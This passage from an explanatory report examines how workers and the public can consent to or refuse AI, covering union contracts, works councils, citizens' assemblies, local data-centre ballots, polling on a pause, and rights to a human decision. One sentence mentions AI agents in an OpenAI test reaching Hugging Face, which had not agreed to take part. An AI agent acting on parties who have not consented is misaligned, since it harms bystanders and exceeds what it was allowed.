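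German employers often use half a month's pay for each year of service as the starting point for severance. A handler with ten years' service would get $25,000, and 80 of them would get $2 million, about five months of the salaries the insurer expects to save. Few companies would abandon the plan because of this expense.

The council has other ways to apply pressure. The insurer must hear the council's views before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. If the insurer skips the talks on the cuts, the handlers can claim extra compensation, and some regional courts will halt dismissals until the talks are held. The council might use its legal power over the monitoring software to influence the jobs, by agreeing to the software only if the insurer promises to retrain some of the handlers. A handler can also challenge her dismissal in court, but judges ask whether her job has really gone and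 whether the insurer chose fairly whom to dismiss, not whether replacing her with AI was a good idea.

### Refusal by contract

American unions have obtained stronger terms by striking. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 before settling with the film and television studios. According to the union's summary, a company "can't require the writer to use AI software". It must tell the writer if material it provides came from AI, and AI-generated text can't reduce the writer's credit. The agreement doesn't forbid studios from generating scripts with AI. Its minimum number of writers for most series does more to protect jobs, because studios can't count software toward the minimum.

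The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, settled its own strike with the studios later that year. Under the agreement, a producer needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica of her. The consent must be "clear and conspicuous" and rest on a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. But if a producer creates a synthetic performer that resembles nobody in particular, it owes the union only notice and a chance to bargain, so an actor can't refuse to be replaced by one.

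These terms date from 2023, and the agreements containing them ran until 1 May 2026 for the writers and 30 June 2026 for the actors. Video-game performers ratified a similar agreement in July 2025, after a strike of almost eleven months. It added a right to suspend consent during a strike, so that a company can't use performers' replicas to generate new material that could help break the strike.

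Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts come closest to having a veto over being replaced. The master contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and the port employers runs to September 2030 and keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment, but they must negotiate staffing and worker protections with the union. The union struck for three days in October 2024, and automation was the last big issue to be settled.

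Terms like the actors' would do little for the claims handlers. A handler could refuse to let the insurer copy her voice for a telephone agent, but the insurer could use another voice. The writers' terms would let her decline to use AI in her own work, but that right would not help her once she had been dismissed. Under terms like the dockworkers', the insurer could not hand claims to a system with no people involved. It could still use AI to help the handlers, and the union would bargain over how many handlers the insurer kept.

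The handlers are unlikely to get such a contract. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Strikes also work because the employer can't easily replace the strikers, but the handlers' employer would believe it had found a replacement. Dockworkers could close ports as long as the ban on full automation kept people in the terminals. Workers who want a veto therefore need to bargain for it before the technology works, when the threat still seems remote and other demands look more urgent.

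### Does a say for workers slow technology down?

Economists have studied several forms of worker representation, though none as strong as the dockworkers' ban. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared German stock corporations founded just before and just after a legal change that took effect in August 1994. The older companies had to keep giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while many of the newer ones did not. Worker representation had no detectable effect on wages and, if anything, companies with it invested more in equipment and buildings. This counts against the fear that owners will stop investing when workers share control. But workers with a third of the seats can always be outvoted, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a power to block.

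*Voice at Work*, by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, examined a 1991 Finnish law that gave staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils in companies with at least 150 employees. Compared with smaller companies, those the law covered became slightly more productive and used slightly more capital per worker. Job security and other measures of job quality improved a little at most. On this evidence, consultation does little to hold companies back or to benefit their staff.

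The evidence on works councils is closer to the insurer's case and less consistent. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes used a large survey of German workplaces and found that those with a council had less digital technology than otherwise similar ones. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because the councils there welcomed machines that reduced physical strain. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini used a 2019 survey covering 28 European countries and found that workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data analytics. Neither result proves that representation caused the difference, since staff may be more likely to organise where management is already planning big changes.

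An OECD survey comes closest to the insurer's industry. It covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke (2023) report that workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effect on their performance and working conditions. But the workers surveyed still had jobs. If the insurer consulted all its handlers, dismissed 80 and then surveyed the rest, it could get similarly positive answers.

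These studies suggest that consultation and minority board seats probably don't harm investment much. They don't show whether a veto would, because a union that can forbid software has a different effect from a council that can only delay it.

### What employers object to

If consultation delayed the insurer's plan by three months, the company would forgo $1.2 million in salary savings. Supporters of consultation reply that the people who do a job know where a new system will fail. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development* argues that introducing technology without workers' input can harm their health and safety and even endanger the public. The insurer's talks would pay for themselves if they had a 10% chance of preventing a $12 million mistake, such as wrongly rejecting thousands of valid claims. Companies that already test their systems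 well have less to gain from such talks, and those that don't are probably the least inclined to hold them.

Some employers object to being singled out for using AI. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked with Hinchey on the New York bill, told the National Law Review that companies "should not be penalized for adopting technologies that improve productivity and competitiveness". The bill's supporters answer that the state can't plan retraining if it doesn't know which jobs are disappearing. In the New York State Senate press release *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), Hinchey says that unchecked corporate use of AI could eliminate "the first two-thirds of our career pipeline". The reports she wants would help test that prediction, and they would be cheap compared with a tax or a veto.

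Companies that operate in many states complain about having to follow different rules in each. The White House proposed in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). A narrower draft federal bill from June would, for three years, stop states from regulating the development of AI models. California's two employment laws might survive that bill because they regulate employers' use of AI rather than its development.

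The objection about competition is the hardest to answer. An insurer that consults its staff, or keeps 80 handlers it could do without, may lose customers to one that doesn't. Commonplace replies that the disadvantage would disappear if all members of the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, made the commitment together. This would work only among members. A new insurer that had used AI from the start would have no handlers to consult or works council to persuade, so none of the rights in the table would slow it down. The dockworkers' ban is easier to sustain because a port can't move and shippers have few others to choose from, whereas customers can switch insurers quickly.

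Industry-wide rules would partly address this problem. Under the same proposal, government, employers and workers would set minimum standards for each large sector, such as explanations of an AI system's decisions and records that people can check. The new insurer would have to follow those standards too. They would raise its costs a little and protect its customers, but it would still employ 80 fewer people than its older rival.

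## Public and individual consent before AI is expanded

Workers who want a say over AI can act through a union or a works council, but the public has no standing body that must agree before a company trains a larger model or builds a data centre to run it. Governments and campaigners have tried several substitutes, only some of which let people say no.

### Legislatures and referendums

A legislature can refuse a use of AI outright. The EU's AI Act bans several, including scoring people on their social behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions. These bans have been binding since February 2025. In July 2025, the US Senate left states free to refuse some AI systems when it voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

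Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has voted on whether anyone may build superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban in September 2026, but President Trump rejected it, arguing that America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee recommended an AI Bill with prohibitions that extend to developing superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). The British government doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

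Companies can go ahead without a vote, so a legislature that does nothing in effect consents. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would instead keep a prohibition in place until the public agreed to lift it. Much of the practical difference would arise when people cannot agree, because development would then stay prohibited instead of continuing.

No country appears to have held a national referendum on AI. The closest recent case may be Switzerland's votes on electronic identity cards. In 2021, 64% of voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued the cards. The government then proposed a voluntary, state-run scheme, which 50.4% of voters approved in September 2025. Both results were binding, and the first forced a redesign that officials could have avoided if they had only been required to consult the public. The second passed the law, though few people would call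 such a narrow majority strong support.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a small group of people, chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and discuss a question for days or months, whereas the millions who vote in a referendum may have spent a few minutes on it. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected EU citizens who gave the European Commission 23 recommendations in November 2026, after three sessions on topics that included AI. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, so the panel was consulted but its consent was not required.

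A group this small can also differ from the public by chance. If 55% of people opposed a plan, a random panel of 150 would fail to produce a majority against it about one time in eight, even if nobody changed their mind. That risk seems tolerable if the panel only gives advice, but it is a reason to put the panel's conclusion to a wider vote if the decision can't be undone. Ireland held such a vote in 2018 after its assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion.

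In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes an assembly with more power. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Federal contracts could then require a company's models to follow one of the three. Companies could refuse and lose the business, but Frazier expects few to do so. This would give the public real influence over how models behave, but the assembly would have no power to decide that a model should not exist.

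### Local votes on data centres

The clearest refusals so far have come from American towns. The election site Ballotpedia counted at least 50 local measures on data centres during 2026 (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter limits. Other counts of the November votes range from just under 40 to 47, but in every count the industry won only one. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures.

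The measures varied widely. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that nearly 77% of voters in Upper Sandusky chose to put a data centre ban in the city's charter, while Wilmington's voters rejected four zoning changes for particular sites. One Kansas measure, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), bans for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse the ban, so local officials cannot lift it themselves.

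In November 2025, the city commission in Piqua, Ohio, approved a data centre project by Meta. A year later, residents voted two to one to ban data centres and removed three commissioners, including the mayor. But a ban may not stop a project that already has its permits.

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, gave the data-centre industry its only win. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that builders broke ground less than a month after residents learned of the project in September 2025, and that the town voted more than a year after construction started. The mayor and the chamber of commerce urged voters to reject the proposed restrictions, and about three-quarters did. Michael Swartz, who organised the petition, said of the town's ballot wording that "even I would've voted no". A councilman warned that if the measure passed,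 the developer might try to detach its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

The Harwood vote is a poor test of whether voters would have agreed to the data centre beforehand, because they were choosing between a project with tax revenue and perhaps the same project without it. They may still have wanted the data centre. They had only a few weeks to object before construction began, compared with a year to argue over the measure. Secrecy can shorten the time to object further. Trahant (2026), in *Demanding better conversations about data centers*, argues that no elected official should ever sign a non-disclosure agreement.

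These votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI itself. A canvasser in Florida told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up data centres along with their utility bills. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose AI in general. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer can also build it elsewhere, and Harwood's developer had first considered nearby Fargo. Local refusals would slow AI as a whole only if there were enough of them to make suitable sites scarce or expensive.

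### Free, prior and informed consent

The standard for such decisions is more developed for Indigenous peoples. The UN's 2007 declaration on their rights says that states should consult them through their own representatives to obtain their "free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands. This means they must give consent without pressure and with knowledge of the facts. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and governments often treat it as only a duty to consult.

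At a UN meeting in July 2026, Indigenous leaders asked governments and developers to apply this standard to data centres, according to Grist's *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*. Some Indigenous communities welcome the projects for the income, and the standard lets them accept them on their own terms.

A community's power to refuse a data centre depends largely on who controls the land. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma runs a 5,570-acre ranch that supplies food to its citizens. Mother Jones' *In Indian Country, Data Centers Come With a Familiar Threat of Colonialism* (2026) describes proposed tribal legislation that would rezone the ranch for industry, which could make way for a data centre. Because the tribe owns the land, its government could veto the project. But citizens first heard of the plan through rumours, which falls well short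 of informed consent even if their representatives knew more.

A tribe has much less power over a project that is near its land but not on it. Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI in New Mexico, is near the Ysleta del Sur Pueblo, which is across the state line in Texas. A lawyer for New Mexico's water commission told Truthout, for its article *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers*, that the commission had not contacted the Pueblo and didn't expect the project to affect it. Truthout, which opposes such projects, also reports that New Mexico's Supreme Court temporarily halted construction in August 2026. The halt bound the developers, but the court ordered it for an air quality review, not because anyone had failed to seek consent.

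### How much support is "strong public buy-in"?

"Strong public buy-in" lacks the fixed question, list of voters and threshold of a ballot measure, so people usually turn to polls to gauge it. The best recent independent poll is probably AP-NORC's from September 2026, for which it interviewed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Two online polls came out the same month. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Public First surveyed 2,064 for Politico, according to The Blaze. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports an older poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025.

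| Reported by | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| The Straits Times | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the world | 73% safe, 23% ahead |
| Labow | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |
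| The Straits Times | Slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| The Blaze | Pause development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

Support for caution shrinks as the question becomes more specific. Almost anyone can favour careful development because it forbids nothing in particular, but a pause means giving something up. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents split over whether slowing down was acceptable when the pollsters mentioned falling behind other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans want AI stopped completely.

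Both sides could cite the last row of the table in their favor, depending on the rule for consent. Only 48% want a pause, so development would continue under a rule that allows it unless a majority objects. It would stop under a rule that requires a majority to agree, because only 31% want it to go on. The outcome therefore depends on how the rule counts people who don't know. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires agreement, so under its standard they should count as not having agreed.

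#### Who paid for the poll

Campaigners' polls sometimes get results similar to those of independent polls. The Future of Life Institute found 83% support for prompt shutdown mechanisms. AP-NORC's independent poll found that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two questions aren't identical, but the independent result makes it less likely that the Institute's wording produced most of the support.

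Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports a 2023 poll in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, commissioned the poll. None of the independent polls in the table covered superintelligence, so they can't confirm that figure. They suggest only that support for a pause in AI development, which is different from a prohibition, was below half three years later.

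Wording has a large effect even within one survey. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, asked Americans about building data centres for its *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026). Opponents led by 16 percentage points when fossil fuels would power the centres, and supporters led by 25 points when the power was clean, a swing of 41 points.

Independent polls on local data centres also differ. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents to a July poll for Politico opposed one within three miles of home. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 61% opposed one nearby in June and July, and a Quinnipiac poll in September put the share at 72%. Part of the gap may reflect a real rise in opposition, which had grown 12 points in four months in the Annenberg survey. But the Politico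 and Annenberg polls were taken close together, so the question wording or answer options probably explain much of their 20-point difference.

#### Which public

The same Politico poll covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, 45% to 51% of respondents wanted a pause and 31% to 40% wanted to continue, according to a Ukrainian news report, IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). These countries hold about 8% of the world's people, so if superintelligence could endanger everyone, their agreement or refusal would not amount to a decision by humanity.

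Public buy-in could also rise without AI becoming any safer. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. An advertising campaign that raised trust in these companies might therefore produce buy-in, which is a good reason for the *Statement on Superintelligence* to require scientific agreement as well.

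A workable consent condition would have to specify the kind of system people are agreeing to, who may vote and what majority is enough. It might also require two votes a year apart, because opinions on data centres have changed so quickly. Polls could help show when a vote is worth holding, but their results depend too much on how the questions are worded for them to replace a vote.

### The right to a human decision

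Individuals already have some rights to refuse, mostly over decisions about themselves. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

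The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the article in 2023 by holding that such decisions are forbidden in principle, so people don't need to object first. It also held that a credit agency's score can itself count as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a lender can't escape the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal.

If the council that wants AI to decide housing claims were in the EU, it could not simply hand the decisions to AI. But a national law could authorise it to do so if the law protected claimants' rights and interests, and claimants might then have no right to refuse. The article also wouldn't apply if a caseworker properly considered each AI recommendation and made the decision herself. The article therefore keeps a person involved in many cases, but claimants can't use it to stop the council from using AI on their files.

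Governments have been loosening these rules. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed letting companies automate decisions needed for a contract even when a person could make them.

The United States came closest to a general principle in October 2022, when the Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its section on "human alternatives" said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate" and reach a person who could fix problems. The Blueprint had no legal force, but in March 2024 the administration turned part of it into rules requiring federal agencies to offer a human alternative, where practicable, to AI systems that affected people's rights. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his budget office replaced the agency rules that April.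 The new rules keep human review and appeals for high-impact decisions but drop the requirement to let people opt out.

California has gone further for private companies. From January 2027, its privacy regulations will let people opt out when a business uses automated technology, with little human involvement, to make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing or health care. However, a business can usually refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision afterwards to a person with the power to overturn it.

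Other measures concern modest rights in customer service that people could use every week. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 entitles customers of large companies to speak to a person instead of a machine. A US Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a human on request.

### Why opting out doesn't protect a bystander

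An opt-out works when the person who refuses is the one the system would have affected. Someone who refuses to ride in driverless cars can still be hit by one. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and no setting in its account could have kept the agents out. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still pay more for electricity because of a nearby data centre.

Even users can't always opt out of a system. Kane (2026) points out in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that a person may turn off location tracking on social media while a ride-hailing app keeps recording where she goes, and that companies can combine data from several apps to fill the gaps. She could give up her smartphone, but that might cut her off from her community.

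Other people's choices can also make it harder to get a human decision. Suppose the council employs 30 caseworkers for 3,000 housing claims a year, or 100 claims each. If 90% of claimants accept an AI decision, it needs only three caseworkers for the remaining 300. If one then leaves, the other two have 150 claims each and the wait for a human decision grows. More claimants then choose AI to avoid the wait, which gives the council less reason to replace the caseworker. Although each claimant chose freely, together they may have removed the choice for later claimants. An individual right to a human decision therefore needs a collective guarantee, such as a minimum number of caseworkers or a maximum wait.

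People seem to distinguish between public and individual consent. In an October 2026 poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 42% said it was good for society. Someone can sensibly use a product every day and still vote to restrict it, so companies shouldn't treat user numbers as a measure of public consent.

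### Objections to asking the public

A country that refuses to develop a dangerous AI system can keep it out of its own courts and hospitals, but another country may build it anyway. If the system could endanger everyone, one country's refusal does little to remove the danger. A country could instead vote to stop once its rivals accept the same limits and inspections. This would suit voters who favour a pause but fear falling behind, though the risk would remain until the rivals agreed. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, want a global assembly to bring the public into such decisions. The assembly might make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it couldn't compel a government to sign one.

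A second objection is that voters have already consented by electing a government. This is partly right, because legislators can weigh AI against jobs, defence and other concerns, which voters can't do through a single ballot question. But an election settles hundreds of issues at once. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and they had no obvious way to express that in a general election. In Piqua, elected commissioners approved a project, and voters then banned projects of that kind by two to one. Ordinary legislation is probably enough for uses of AI that a later government could reverse, but a separate vote seems worth the trouble where reversal would be very difficult.

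Assemblies can also be captured or ignored. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so the companies would help teach the people who are supposed to judge them. Critics of the industry should have an equal part in choosing the materials and witnesses. Money is a danger in referendums too, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1 on the 2026 measures but lost nearly all of them.

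More often, governments ignore what citizens' assemblies recommend. President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. A government could bind itself in advance to hold a referendum, or at least a recorded vote in parliament, on an assembly's main recommendation by a fixed date. Ministers who dislike the idea of an assembly on AI would probably like this version even less, because they could no longer set the recommendation aside without a vote.
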